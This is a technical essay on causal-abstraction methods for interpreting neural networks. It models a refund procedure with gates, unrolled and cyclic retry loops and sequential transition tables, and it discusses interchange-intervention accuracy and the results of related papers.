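They find vacuous arrows by writing each variable's mechanism as a tree of questions. In the tree for O, the first question might be the value of I. If I = 0, the route ends at "refuse". If I = 1, the next question is the value of G, and the value of V1 is needed only if G = 1. An arrow is vacuous in a context if the variable it comes from is not on any route the context allows. When I = 0, the only route contains neither G nor V1, so the arrows from G and V1 into O disappear.

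The order of the questions in the tree affects which independencies the test can find. Asking about G first would give the same outcomes, but G would then appear on every route, and the test would not detect that G is irrelevant when I = 0. The test can find more of the independencies when the tree follows the order of the written steps.

Boutilier and colleagues also consider redrawing the graph with one variable for each branch and a "multiplexer" that passes on the value of the chosen branch. This is the selector Y = G·A + (1 − G)·B. Suppose a yes-or-no variable has five yes-or-no parents, one of which decides whether the first or second pair of the others matters. The original table needs 32 entries, while the redrawn version needs two tables of four and a fixed multiplexer table of eight. But the new graph has arrows from both branches to the multiplexer, so the graph alone doesn't show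 that only one branch matters in any given case.

Minka and Winn's gates do put this information in the diagram. A gate is a box around part of a model, with a selector variable and a key, and its contents are active only when the selector equals the key. The notation raises each factor in the box (the terms whose product gives the joint probability) to the power 1 when the gate is active and 0 when it is inactive, so an inactive factor equals 1 and has no effect. Boxes can be nested, in which case all their conditions must hold. In the refund procedure, D1 and V1 would sit in a box with selector G and key 1, inside a larger box with selector I and key 1.

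Minka and Winn compare a gate with a "pick" factor, which forwards one of two values, both of which always exist. The gate and the pick factor can describe exactly the same probabilities, but an algorithm that approximates those probabilities gives different results for each. Skipping and selecting differ in a similar way, since two models can agree on everything observable but differ in which intermediate quantities exist.

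An intervention can be represented as a branch. In *Causality with Gates*, Winn (2012) adds a variable that records whether someone has intervened on Z. If so, one gate sets Z to the chosen value, and if not, another lets Z depend on its usual causes. He extends the graphical test by removing everything inside gates that are off, and shows that do-calculus, the standard set of rules for reasoning about interventions, follows from the extended test. The extension covers gates that contain factors but not gates that contain variables, so it would need further work to apply to a model in which D1 and V1 become ⊥.

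Leaving context-specific independence out of the graph can make causal effects harder to identify, as well as making the graph harder to read. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2019) shows that methods based on do-calculus are incomplete when such independencies hold, so they can miss causal effects that could be determined from passive observation. This matters less for neural networks, because researchers can intervene on them directly. Duarte and Solus (2021) are more useful for that purpose, because they define a family of models in which interventions can be specific to a context. A tester could use this idea to state that a change to V1's mechanism applies only to customers who have reached verification.

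### Combining several causal models

If a network works differently on different inputs, researchers can also use several small causal models instead of one with gates. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) divides the possible inputs into groups and assigns a model to each group. The models have the same input and output variables but different intermediate variables. On each input, the assigned model's intermediate variables take their usual values and those of the other models take a null value, which plays the same role as ⊥.

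Their example is the sum X + Y + Z. The combined model adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once if X is greater than 6. This last case is the trivial model. Its only intermediate variable is the finished answer, so it fits any network that adds correctly, whatever method the network uses.

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They looked for each intermediate variable in a 256-dimensional subspace of the activations. Up to layer 4, they could locate X, Y and Z separately, and by layer 11 only the full sum remained. Between those layers, all the non-trivial causal models were only partly accurate, which suggested that the network was at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

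To find the groups, they tested swaps between pairs of inputs in both directions. For each model, a greedy algorithm then built the largest group it could while keeping IIA within the group above a chosen threshold. Inputs that fitted no group went to the trivial model. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs assigned to its other models. A higher threshold generally means lower strength, because fewer inputs qualify.

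On the addition task, which has 1,000 possible inputs, combined models at layer 7 were stronger than single ones at IIA thresholds of 0.9 and above. The second task, analyzed at layer 10, was to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 1, one combination covered 75% of the inputs and another covered 88%, while the single models they contained covered 50% or less. At a threshold of 0.8, all the single and combined models covered every input.

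This approach has two limitations for a procedure with branches. The input alone decides which model applies, so the combined model has no gate variable that a tester could set to 1. IIA within a group counts only swaps between members of that group, so it would exclude the most informative test of the refund procedure, which is a swap between customers on different branches. A combined model can indicate that the network has branches, but testing what controls them requires a variable such as G or H1.

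### When most swaps predict no change

Inactive branches also distort IIA. Suppose testers move V1 between 1,000 pairs of runs, always taking the source from a run that reached the first verdict. Among the bases, 80% pass the identity check, and half of those concern recent purchases, so 400 runs reach the first draft. In half of these, the source's verdict differs from the base's. The share of swaps for which the high-level model predicts a change is

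0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

The other 800 swaps should not change the output. If the network follows the procedure on ordinary inputs, an alignment with a site that has no effect on the output will score an IIA of 0.8.

The remedy is to score cases where the base run reaches V1 (active) separately from cases where it stops earlier (inactive). The table below gives the number of correct results for four possible sites.

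| Site | Active, change predicted (of 200) | Active, no change predicted (of 200) | Inactive (of 600) | Overall IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network ignores it | 0 | 200 | 600 | 0.80 |
| It holds the finished outcome | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.40 |
| It holds V1 and some other information | 180 | 190 | 420 | 0.79 |
| It holds exactly V1 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1.00 |

Overall IIA ranks the ignored site just above the mixed site, which holds V1 along with other information. In active cases the ranking reverses, with the ignored site scoring 0.5 and the mixed site 0.925. The ignored site's 0.5 comes entirely from swaps with no predicted change. It scores 0 on swaps with a predicted change, so those are worth reporting separately too.

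Active cases alone cannot show that a site holds V1, because the site that holds the finished outcome also passes all 400 of them. When both runs reach the verdict, replacing the whole outcome has the same effect as replacing V1. The inactive cases distinguish the two sites, because moving the outcome "send draft 1" into a refused customer's run overrides the refusal. The prediction therefore needs a condition, sometimes called a gated transport rule, that the source's verdict takes effect only if the base run reaches the check.

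Testers can also change the mix of cases. In Geiger and colleagues' definition, IIA depends on a probability distribution over interventions, so the same alignment can score differently under different distributions. Choosing pairs so that the causal model predicts a change for half of them would lower the ignored site's score from 0.8 to 0.5, but the score would still combine active and inactive errors.

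The same calculation casts some doubt on the results for the logical expressions. Swapping X changes the answer only if the two inputs have different values of X and the rest of the base's expression doesn't already determine the answer, which is true of about a quarter of pairs. An alignment that did nothing would therefore have an IIA of about 0.75, only slightly below the threshold of 0.8.

An alignment that does nothing can pass even when the required IIA is 1. The model predicts no change when X is swapped among the 32 inputs in which X is true, so such an alignment is perfectly accurate on half of all inputs. A second model, for whether a "not" precedes X, could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, bringing the total to 75%. Pîslar and colleagues found their alignments by training, and these figures don't show that the alignments did nothing, but coverage of 50% or 75%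 can't rule it out. The objection is weaker for their addition results. With numbers from 1 to 10, an alignment for X that did nothing would have an IIA of about 0.1, and a group on which it was perfectly accurate could contain at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs.

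## Retry loops in unrolled and cyclic models

The halt-flag model ends with the verdict on the first draft, and its outcome "redraft" stands for every later attempt. Either an unrolled or a cyclic model can represent the rest of the loop. An unrolled model gives each attempt its own copy of the draft and the verdict, and stays acyclic. A cyclic model replaces all the attempts with one equation that the final draft must satisfy.

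### Three copies of the loop

In this example, the customer has passed the identity and age checks, and R is again the text of the request. The refund procedure allows three drafts, so the unrolled model has three draft variables and three verdict variables.

| Variable | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| D1 | a draft that depends on R |
| D2, D3 | each is a revision of the draft before, given R, if the verdict before is 0; otherwise ⊥ |
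| V1, V2, V3 | each is ⊥ if the draft with the same number is ⊥; otherwise 1 if that draft passes verification, and 0 if not |
| O | "send draft k" if Vk = 1 and every earlier verdict is 0; "hand over" if all three verdicts are 0; otherwise "error" |

This part of the model needs no halt flag, because a verdict is 0 only if the loop has reached that verdict and must continue.

If the first draft fails and the second passes, then V1 = 0, V2 = 1, D3 and V3 are ⊥, and O is "send draft 2". If a tester sets V2 to 0 in this run, V1 stays 0 and the model writes a third draft. O becomes "send draft 3" if that draft passes and "hand over" if it fails.

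The unrolled model also shows how often the loop runs out of attempts. If each draft passes with probability one half, independently of the others, the model sends the first draft in 1/2 of cases, the second in 1/4 and the third in 1/8. It hands over the remaining 1/8. For a pass rate p and a limit of n drafts, the share of cases handed over is

(1 − p)^n

This depends heavily on drafts passing or failing independently of one another. If half of all requests are so easy that every draft passes, and the other half so hard that none does, the first draft still passes half the time, but the procedure now hands over half of the requests.

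An acyclic model can express any loop by unrolling it, provided the number of repetitions has a known limit, but the model grows with that limit. A limit of ten drafts requires twenty loop variables, each of which must be aligned to a site. Late attempts are also hard to test because few runs reach them. If each draft independently has a one-half chance of passing, a quarter of runs reach the third verdict and one in 512 reaches the tenth.

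Some instructions, such as "Keep revising until the reply passes", state no limit. An analyst who models this one with three drafts has added a "hand over" outcome that the text does not contain, and the model will be wrong about any run that needs a fourth draft. The network's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) can supply a limit instead. If it has room for 40 drafts, 40 copies cover every possible run. But that limit comes from the network, not the procedure, so the same instructions would need a new model if the context window grew.

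### Bubble sort with unlimited passes

A modeller can avoid choosing a limit by allowing infinitely many copies. Geiger and colleagues do this for bubble sort, a simple algorithm for sorting a list of numbers, and then simplify the infinite acyclic model into a cyclic one.

In each pass, bubble sort compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger. It then does the same with the second and third numbers of the resulting list, and so on to the end. It repeats these passes until no more swaps are needed. For the list (3, 2, 1), the first pass swaps 3 with 2 and then 3 with 1:

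| Row | List |
|---|---|
| 1 (input) | (3, 2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 3) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 3) |
| 4 | (1, 2, 3) |

Rows 3 and 4 are the same, so the list is sorted. A list of k numbers in reverse order needs k − 1 passes to sort and one more to confirm that nothing changes, so no fixed number of rows is enough for every list.

The infinite model has variables for the numbers in each row, for the result of each comparison, and for the number that the pass is currently carrying to the right. Positions beyond the end of the list hold ⊥, which means here that the computation does not use the variable. The rows after the list is sorted do not become ⊥, however. They repeat the sorted list forever. (Some of the displayed formulas do not match this description, either in the original paper or in its 2025 journal version, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*. As printed, they turn the last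 number in the list into ⊥ after every pass.)

Geiger and colleagues first remove the comparisons and the carried numbers, which leaves only the rows. After a pass, position i holds the smaller of two numbers: the one that was at position i + 1, and the largest of those that were at positions 1 to i. In the first pass over (3, 2, 1), for example, position 2 receives the smaller of 1 and 3, which is 1. The last position has no neighbour on its right, so it receives the largest number in the list. This model is still acyclic because each row depends only on the row above it.

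They then merge all the rows after the input, so that each position in the list has one variable containing its whole history. For (3, 2, 1), the histories are:

- Position 1: 2, 1, 1, 1, …
- Position 2: 1, 2, 2, 2, …
- Position 3: 3, 3, 3, 3, …

Merging creates cycles. In row 3, the numbers at positions 1 and 2 each depend on the other position's number in row 2. The graph therefore has arrows in both directions between the two histories, although no individual number depends on itself. Each input still has only one solution, because the input determines row 2, row 2 determines row 3, and so on.

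Finally, they replace each history with the value on which it settles, here 1, 2 and 3. This discards information about the individual passes. For example, (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have the same final values, but (2, 1, 3) reaches them in one fewer pass. The merged histories, before they are replaced, still contain that difference.

If the input row remains in the model, the final values are unique, but the mechanisms only map an unsorted list to its sorted version. The other option is to drop the input and require only that another pass would change nothing, in which case (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9) are both solutions. Geiger and colleagues also say that any sorted list is a solution of their cyclic model.

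The refund loop becomes cyclic in the same way, even with only three attempts, if we merge the three drafts into one variable and the three verdicts into another. V1 depends on D1, and D2 depends on V1, so each merged variable depends on the other. The grouping alone creates the cycle, and the merged variables still contain every draft and every verdict.

Changing a single attempt's verdict is harder after merging, because a hard intervention on the merged verdicts sets all three at once. Setting only the second requires what Geiger and colleagues call an interventional, which builds a variable's new mechanism out of its old one. In one of their examples, an interventional fixes a single digit of a number while the old mechanism still supplies the others. A tester could fix one verdict in the merged history the same way.

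### The loop as an equation

Reducing the retry loop to its final value gives

D = D if D passes, otherwise revise(D)

where D, without a number, is the draft on which the loop settles. The equation assumes that an accepted draft stays in place, like the sorted list, instead of giving way to ⊥. Because D appears on both sides, the graph has an arrow from D to itself, which Geiger and colleagues' definition of a causal model allows.

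Equations like this can have one solution, several or none. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, X is 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is at most 5, there is no solution, because a true Y makes X equal 6, which makes Y false, and a false Y makes X equal 0, which makes Y true. If Y is instead true exactly when X is greater than 5, there are two solutions, X = 6 with Y true and X = 0 with Y false.

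The retry equation behaves the same way. In the table below, a to d are complete drafts, and each row lists every draft that exists in that case.

| Effect of revising failed drafts | Drafts that pass | Solutions | A run that starts with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a becomes b, b becomes c | c and d | c and d | ends with c |
| a becomes b, b becomes a | c | c | never ends |
| a becomes b, b becomes a | none | none | never ends |
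| a stays the same | none | a | never ends |

Every draft that passes is a solution, so the equation does not determine which one a run reaches. When c and d both pass, d is a solution even though a run that starts with a can never produce it. When revision alternates between a and b, and c would pass, the equation has a solution but the run never reaches it. When revision leaves a failed draft unchanged, that draft is also a solution. Solving the equation therefore guarantees an acceptable reply only if revision always changes a draft that fails.

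Interventions on the verdict can also leave the cyclic model with several solutions or none. We can give the verdict its own variable V, which is 1 if D passes and 0 if not, so that D keeps its value when V = 1 and equals revise(D) when V = 0. Suppose that c and d pass, that revising c would give d, and that revising d would give c. Setting V to 1 leaves the equation D = D, which all four drafts solve. Setting V to 0 leaves D = revise(D), which none of them solves. The unrolled model, by contrast, predicts "send draft 1" if a tester holds every verdict at 1 and "hand over" if the tester holds every verdict at 0.

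Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, show that this is a general feature of cyclic models. An intervention can leave a model that had exactly one solution with several or none, or give a solution to a model that had none. In the third case in the table, for example, the model has no solution until setting V to 1 makes both a and b solutions. A later version of their work, *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, proves that cyclic models have the convenient properties of acyclic ones under certain solvability conditions. It also defines a class of "simple" cyclic models that keep many of these properties.

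*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) is stricter. Its definition of a structural equation model requires a unique solution under every intervention that the model covers. With two acceptable drafts, the retry equation does not meet this definition even before any intervention.

### When a cyclic model describes a process exactly

Rubenstein and colleagues also identify a case in which a cyclic model gives exactly the right predictions about an acyclic process. The process has a state x_t at each time t, usually a list of several numbers, and follows the rule

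x_(t+1) = A·x_t + E

where A is a matrix and E is a random term that keeps the same value at every step. They assume that A is a contraction, which means that each step brings any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed factor. The process then settles on a limit, and the equations for that limit may be cyclic.

For example, let two numbers x and y follow these rules at every step:

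- The new x is half the old y, plus 1.
- The new y is half the old x, plus 1.

Starting from (0, 0), the process goes through (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (1.75, 1.75) and approaches (2, 2). It approaches the same limit from (10, 0) or any other start. At the limit, x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1. These equations are cyclic, and their only solution is x = y = 2.

The equations also predict the effect of holding a variable fixed. Holding x at 4 at every step makes the process settle with y = 3, and replacing the equation for x with x = 4 gives the same answer. If x is set to 4 at only one step, the process returns to (2, 2). The cyclic model can't represent this second intervention because it has no variable for x at a particular step. The theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues covers only interventions that hold a variable at the same value throughout.

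*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the same property for a class of random processes in discrete time. Intervening on the process and then letting it settle gives the same result as letting it settle first and then intervening on the equations.

These results answer the objection that variables in a cyclic model can't all come after their causes, as they can in an acyclic one. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that a cyclic model can instead describe where an acyclic process ends up.

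However, their theorem does not apply to the retry loop, because the loop is not a contraction. A contraction approaches the same fixed point from every starting state, but the retry loop stops at the first acceptable draft, so different first drafts can lead to different replies. Bubble sort is not a contraction either, since every sorted list is a fixed point. In both cases, the end state depends on the starting state, which the equation does not contain.

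Because interventions must last for the whole process, setting V to 0 in the retry equation represents a verifier that rejects every draft, not one that rejects only the second.

The equation cannot predict the number of attempts either. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of two types of cholesterol with opposite effects on the disease, so two diets can raise the total equally and still affect the heart in opposite ways.

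Setting the final draft, D, to c is ambiguous in the same way if the outcome includes the draft's number. A tester could insert c as draft 1, which gives the outcome "send draft 1", or as draft 3 in a run whose first two drafts fail, which gives "send draft 3". Both make c the final draft, so a model that contains only D has to treat all the sending outcomes as one.

### Comparing a cyclic model with a network

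Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions only for acyclic models. These interventions copy the value a variable has in the source run, but a cyclic model may give that variable several values or none.

A more general version of the comparison in the first section uses sets of solutions. After each intervention that has a translation, the network's translated solutions must match the high-level model's solutions exactly.

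The blog post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* explains that this condition applies to models with or without feedback loops and may cover only a chosen set of interventions. It reports that Beckers and Halpern, whose paper the post reviews, consider the condition too general for most purposes because it allows any pairing of low-level and high-level interventions that gives matching predictions.

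The condition is very strict for the retry equation, though. If we fix the input and the random draws, a network has exactly one solution, so the high-level model must have exactly one too. An equation with the solutions c and d therefore fails the condition even if the network always ends with c.

An equation with no solution also fails to match the network. Suppose the network alternates between drafts a and b until its context window is full. The run then has no final draft to translate, and Geiger and colleagues count a comparison as false when the translation is undefined. The two therefore don't match, even though the loop never settles and the equation has no solution.

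One way to repair the test is to put the starting draft back into the model as an input. This makes the solution unique whenever the run ends, but the mechanism for D must then compute the entire loop in one step, and it no longer shows how the network gets from the first draft to the last. Another way is to require only that the draft the network settles on is one of the solutions. This weaker test does not predict which reply the customer receives, but it still checks the equation's claim that the loop never settles on a draft it would still revise.

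This claim needs no limit on the number of attempts, and a tester can check it directly. Suppose the network rejects two drafts and accepts the third. The tester then reruns the same request, replacing the first draft with the text of the accepted one. According to the equation, the network should accept it immediately, because whether a draft passes depends on its text and not on how many drafts came before it.

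A network could fail this test by becoming more lenient as its attempts run out, accepting as draft 3 a text it would reject as draft 1. An unrolled model can represent this behaviour by giving V3 a different mechanism from V1. The retry equation can't, because it applies the same check to every attempt, just as sequential models reuse one rule at every step.

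## Sequential models with an explicit current step

A sequential model represents a procedure by its current state and a rule for getting to the next one. The state at step t has two parts:

s_t = (c_t, m_t)

The control state c_t records which step of the procedure is current. The memory m_t holds anything that later steps may need, such as a draft or a verdict. A single transition rule F produces every new state:

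s_(t+1) = F(s_t, x_t)

Here x_t is the external input at step t. In the refund procedure, it consists of the credentials C, the purchase age A and the request R, which stay the same throughout the run. If the network samples its text, x_t also includes the random draws.

### The refund procedure as a transition table

The memory needs three variables: the number of drafts so far (n), the current draft (D) and the latest verdict (V). At the start, c is "identify", n is 0, and D and V are ⊥. Each row of the table gives part of F.

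| Current step c | Change to memory | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| identify | none | "age" if C matches the customer's record; otherwise "refuse" |
| age | none | "draft" if A is at most 30; otherwise "escalate" |
| draft | n goes up by 1; D becomes a new draft, based on R and any draft before; V becomes ⊥ | "verify" |
| verify | V becomes 1 if D passes, 0 if it fails, and ⊥ if there is no draft | "decide" |
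| decide | none | "send" if V = 1; "draft" if V = 0 and n is below 3; "hand over" if V = 0 and n is 3 or more; "error" if V = ⊥ |
| refuse, escalate, send, hand over, error | none | the same step again |

The last row has the same effect as the halt flag, because c can't leave a final step once it reaches one. The outcome is the final value of c, plus n if that value is "send".

In this example, a customer has valid credentials and a purchase 10 days old. The first draft, d1, fails, and the second, d2, passes.

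| t | c | n | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | identify | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 1 | age | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 2 | draft | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 3 | verify | 1 | d1 | ⊥ |
| 4 | decide | 1 | d1 | 0 |
| 5 | draft | 1 | d1 | 0 |
| 6 | verify | 2 | d2 | ⊥ |
| 7 | decide | 2 | d2 | 1 |
| 8 | send | 2 | d2 | 1 |

"Verify" and "decide" have separate rows so that a tester can change the verdict V between them. If one row computed V and also chose the next step, c would already have its new value when V appeared, so changing V would not affect that choice. The identity check does both in one row. It leaves nothing in memory, and its result appears only as the next value of c.

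Splitting the state into parts makes the model harder to satisfy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes an early view in philosophy that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be paired with the model's states so that the transitions match. Critics argued that this condition was too easy to meet. David Chalmers responded with automata whose states have several components, and required the causal relations among the system's parts to match those among the components. In the refund procedure, a tester must therefore be able to change V without changing c, n or D.

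Translating a written procedure into such a model can introduce errors. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, turn a written scoring system for stroke severity into an executable causal model. When it built the causal model one variable at a time, 52 of 100 attempts passed all the checks and matched a reference the researchers had verified by hand, compared with 20 when it wrote the whole model at once.

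### Changing the verdict and changing the step

An intervention on memory changes the information the procedure uses, while an intervention on control makes the procedure jump to another step. The table shows both kinds in the run traced above, which ends with "send draft 2" without intervention.

| Time | Set V to 1 | Set c to "send" |
|---|---|---|
| t = 3, before verification | send draft 2 | send draft 1 |
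| t = 4, after verification | send draft 1 | send draft 1 |

At t = 3, changing V has no effect because the verification step overwrites it. The jump takes effect immediately and sends an unverified draft. At t = 4, both interventions send the first draft, but V is 1 after changing V and still 0 after the jump. A tester who tried only t = 4 could not tell from the outcome whether a site held the verdict or the current step.

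Jumps can also resume a procedure that has ended. For a customer who failed the identity check, setting c to "age" has the same effect as releasing the halt flag. Setting c to "draft" skips the age check as well, and setting it back to "identify" leads to the same refusal.

### What the sequential form adds

A sequential model run for a fixed number of steps is still an acyclic causal model. With at most three drafts, every run reaches a final step by t = 11, so twelve copies of the state, s_0 to s_11, are enough. Each copy depends only on the one before it and on the input. The interventions in the last table are ordinary hard interventions on V_3, c_3, V_4 and c_4.

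The sequential model adds the claim that the same mechanism is used for every repetition. In the unrolled model, V1, V2 and V3 have separate mechanisms, which can be identical but don't have to be. The sequential model has only one "verify" row, and its verdict must depend on the draft D, not on the attempt number n. Otherwise, a modeller could write "pass if D is faultless, or if n = 3 and D is tolerable", and with enough such exceptions the sequential model could reproduce any unrolled model.

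The same rule covers runs of any length. To model "Keep revising until the reply passes", we delete the limit of 3 from the "decide" row and add no variables. If no draft ever passes, the run never reaches a final step, but each state in it still has exactly one value. The cyclic equation for the same loop may instead have several solutions or none.

Finally, the order of the steps becomes a variable that a tester can set. As a rule about order alone, "verify before sending" means that if c_t is "send", an earlier control state was "verify". A tester can break this rule by setting c_3 to "send", which no intervention on the first refund model could do.

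### Testing whether attempts share a mechanism

If the attempts share a mechanism, an alignment found on attempt 1 should also work on attempt 2. To check this, the tester trains a rotation that isolates V in first attempts, perhaps at layer 20 and the last token of the check, then freezes it and applies it at the same layer and the last token of the second check. IIA on the second check should be about as high as on new first attempts.

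A stricter version copies a verdict from one attempt to a different attempt. Suppose the base run sends its third draft after two failures, and the source run sends its first. Copying V from the source's first attempt into the base's second should make the base send draft 2. This outcome differs from both originals but depends only on a draft the base run wrote. Swapping the same control variable between two runs can't produce such an outcome, as the first section showed. If the site held the finished outcome instead of the verdict, the swap would give "send draft 1". The unrolled model makes no prediction for this swap unless V1 and V2 share an alignment, because otherwise an activation from V1's site may have no meaning at V2's.

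A site might hold the attempt number n as well as the verdict V. To find out, the tester can copy the site's value from a failed first attempt into the third attempt of a base run that would have sent draft 3. If the site holds only V, the base run now has V = 0 and n = 3, so it hands the case over. If the site also holds n, the base run now has V = 0 and n = 1, so it writes a fourth draft.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, swapped values between steps in this way. They trained small networks to read a series of demonstration tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. One program they tested has a control variable, Phase, which distinguishes demonstration from response, and a memory variable, Count, which goes up by 1 with each demonstration token and down by 1 with each response token. The program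 stops when Count reaches 0 in the response phase. They trained one rotation for the whole sequence and chose the source step and the base step independently. In some recurrent networks, whose hidden state follows a rule of the same form as F, this program matched the results of the swaps better than one with two separate counters.

When Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map, both programs scored above 95% on networks trained on one version of the task. The first program's count is the difference between the second program's two counters, so the flexible map could recover either. The test is therefore most informative about the mechanism when the alignment is simple and the tester doesn't retrain it.

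If the frozen alignment fails on attempt 2 but a newly trained one succeeds, the network may still apply the same rule to both verdicts but encode them differently. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, which favours a shared encoding for drafts written one after another, whereas attempts at different layers of a single forward pass would use different weights. If the frozen alignment succeeds, this shows that the network uses the two verdicts in the same way, but not that it judges drafts by the same standard. Testing whether it does requires giving it the same draft at both attempts.

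### Programs as causal models

A transition table with a memory is a simple program. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) treat programs in general as causal models. Their simulation model consists of a Turing machine and the initial contents of its tape. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite set of rules. Each square of the tape is a variable with the value 0 or 1. To intervene, they set some squares to chosen values and run the program, ignoring any writes to those squares. For a deterministic program, "if α were true, β would be true" means that, with α held fixed, the program either ends with β true or never ends.

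Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, gives the example of a very small program that checks whether the first square of its tape contains 1 and, if so, writes 1 in the second. Starting from an empty tape, it writes nothing. If someone holds the first square at 1, the program writes 1 in the second.

These interventions last for the whole run, like those on the retry equation and unlike setting V_4 or c_4. Holding c at "verify" would make the program check forever, so a jump has to set c once and then release it. Ibeling and Icard's framework also allows only squares on the tape to be held, so a program would have to write its current step on the tape before a tester could intervene on that step.

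### A law that programs can break

Structural equations obey a law called composition, or cautious monotonicity. If A would make both B and C true, then A and B together would make C true. In other words, holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Suppose A makes B and C true in an acyclic model, and we then replace B's mechanism with the constant "true". The original solution still satisfies every mechanism, and an acyclic model has only one solution, so C stays true.

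Programs can break this law. Let K be 1 if the customer's file is marked as checked, and Q be 1 if the program has compared the credentials. Both start at 0, and the program has two lines:

1. If K = 0, set Q to 1.
2. Set K to 1.

Without intervention, the program ends with K = 1 and Q = 1. If a tester holds K at this final value throughout the run, line 1 does nothing, and the program ends with Q = 0 instead.

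In Ibeling and Icard's example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, each look once to see whether the other is already on the way to help Alf. If Alf were in trouble, both would go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would stay at home.

In both examples, one variable stands for two different times. If K_0 is the mark at the start and K_1 the mark at the end, the law holds again, because setting K_1 to 1 changes nothing, while setting K_0 to 1 prevents the comparison. Ibeling and Icard accept this solution but consider requiring time labels everywhere too strict, partly because we may not know the internal timing of a program such as a neural network. For example, an image generator asked for a cityscape might produce clouds and blue sky, but might leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

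The laws that hold for all programs amount to ordinary propositional logic and two principles: a variable that an intervention fixes at a value has that value, and whatever follows logically from the results of an intervention is also a result of it. In deterministic programs that always halt, each intervention also makes any given statement either true or false. None of these principles connects the effects of different interventions.

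The laws are weak because a program can check whether someone is holding a variable fixed by trying to change the variable and then reading it again. It can then behave differently for each combination of held variables. Ibeling and Icard prove that the laws are just as weak for programs with bounded memory, so the weakness does not come from the infinite tape.

### Programs with a causal order

Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, recover the stronger laws by restricting the programs. A program may write each variable only once, and its variables must have a computable order in time in which each can influence only later ones. They call a program with such an order monotone. They also require that holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing, and that every variable has a value under every computable intervention.

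Writing each variable only once would not be enough to restore composition. The two-line program can meet that condition by writing Q = 1 if K's square is blank and Q = 0 otherwise, then writing K = 1. Each square receives one value, but holding K at 1 still changes Q from 1 to 0. Ibeling and Icard restore composition partly by requiring the condition about holding variables at their own values, which excludes this program.

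They prove that the restricted programs are equivalent to acyclic structural equation models with infinitely many variables and computable mechanisms. Every model of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives the same results under every computable intervention. In *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, Ibeling and Icard (2020) extend the equivalence to programs that make random choices.

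The refund procedure fits these restrictions if the program writes each state s_t on new squares, computes it only from the previous state and the input, and never reads a square before writing it. The second draft then gets its own variables, as in the unrolled model, but the same rule computes both drafts' variables. Because runs can have any length, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program, under a given intervention, will ever halt with a given result.

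In this model, the past influences the future only through the present state, so the first draft can affect the third only through what the memory retains in between. A transformer doesn't have to work this way, because attention gives later positions direct access to earlier ones. For example, Grant and colleagues found that shallow transformers recompute the count from earlier tokens.

### Aligning steps that vary in length

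Sequential models are hard to apply to a network mainly because a step of the procedure has no fixed length in the network. A check might take two layers at one token or forty tokens of written reasoning. The first draft might end at position 260 in one run and 310 in another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* defines an ordinary alignment as one that divides the low-level variables into fixed groups, so it can't assign the activation at position 261 to the verdict in one run and to the draft in the other.

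A sequential alignment therefore also needs a boundary rule, which finds the point b(t) in each run where the network has reached state s_t. Write h(b(t)) for the activations at the aligned sites at that point, and π for the map that translates them into a state. The network should then satisfy

π(h(b(t+1))) = F(π(h(b(t))), x_t)

The tester has to reapply the boundary rule after each intervention. Changing a verdict from 1 to 0 should make the network write another draft, and the original run doesn't show where that draft will end. The tester must also choose the rule before seeing which boundaries make the equation hold. Otherwise, the tester could place boundaries so that almost any network appears to follow the procedure.

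Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), which concerns a language for specifying systems, compares a clock that shows hours and minutes with one that shows only hours. To match them, it adds 59 "stuttering" steps, in which the hour clock stays the same, before each change of hour. *Eternity variables to prove simulation of specifications* explains more generally that the detailed system may need steps that the abstract one does not. In a network, every token of the first draft could translate to c = "draft", and the test would consider only the changes from one state to the next.

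Some networks may also combine steps. *Skipping Refinement* (2015) argues that stuttering alone is too strict for optimised systems, which may do the work of several abstract steps in one. A network might verify a draft and choose the next step at once, without a separate "decide" state. An alignment can allow this, but the tester then can't change the verdict between the two steps. If the alignment allowed any number of skipped steps, it would accept a network that went straight from the request to the outcome. Unlimited stuttering is also too permissive, since a network that stayed in "draft" forever would never contradict the table.

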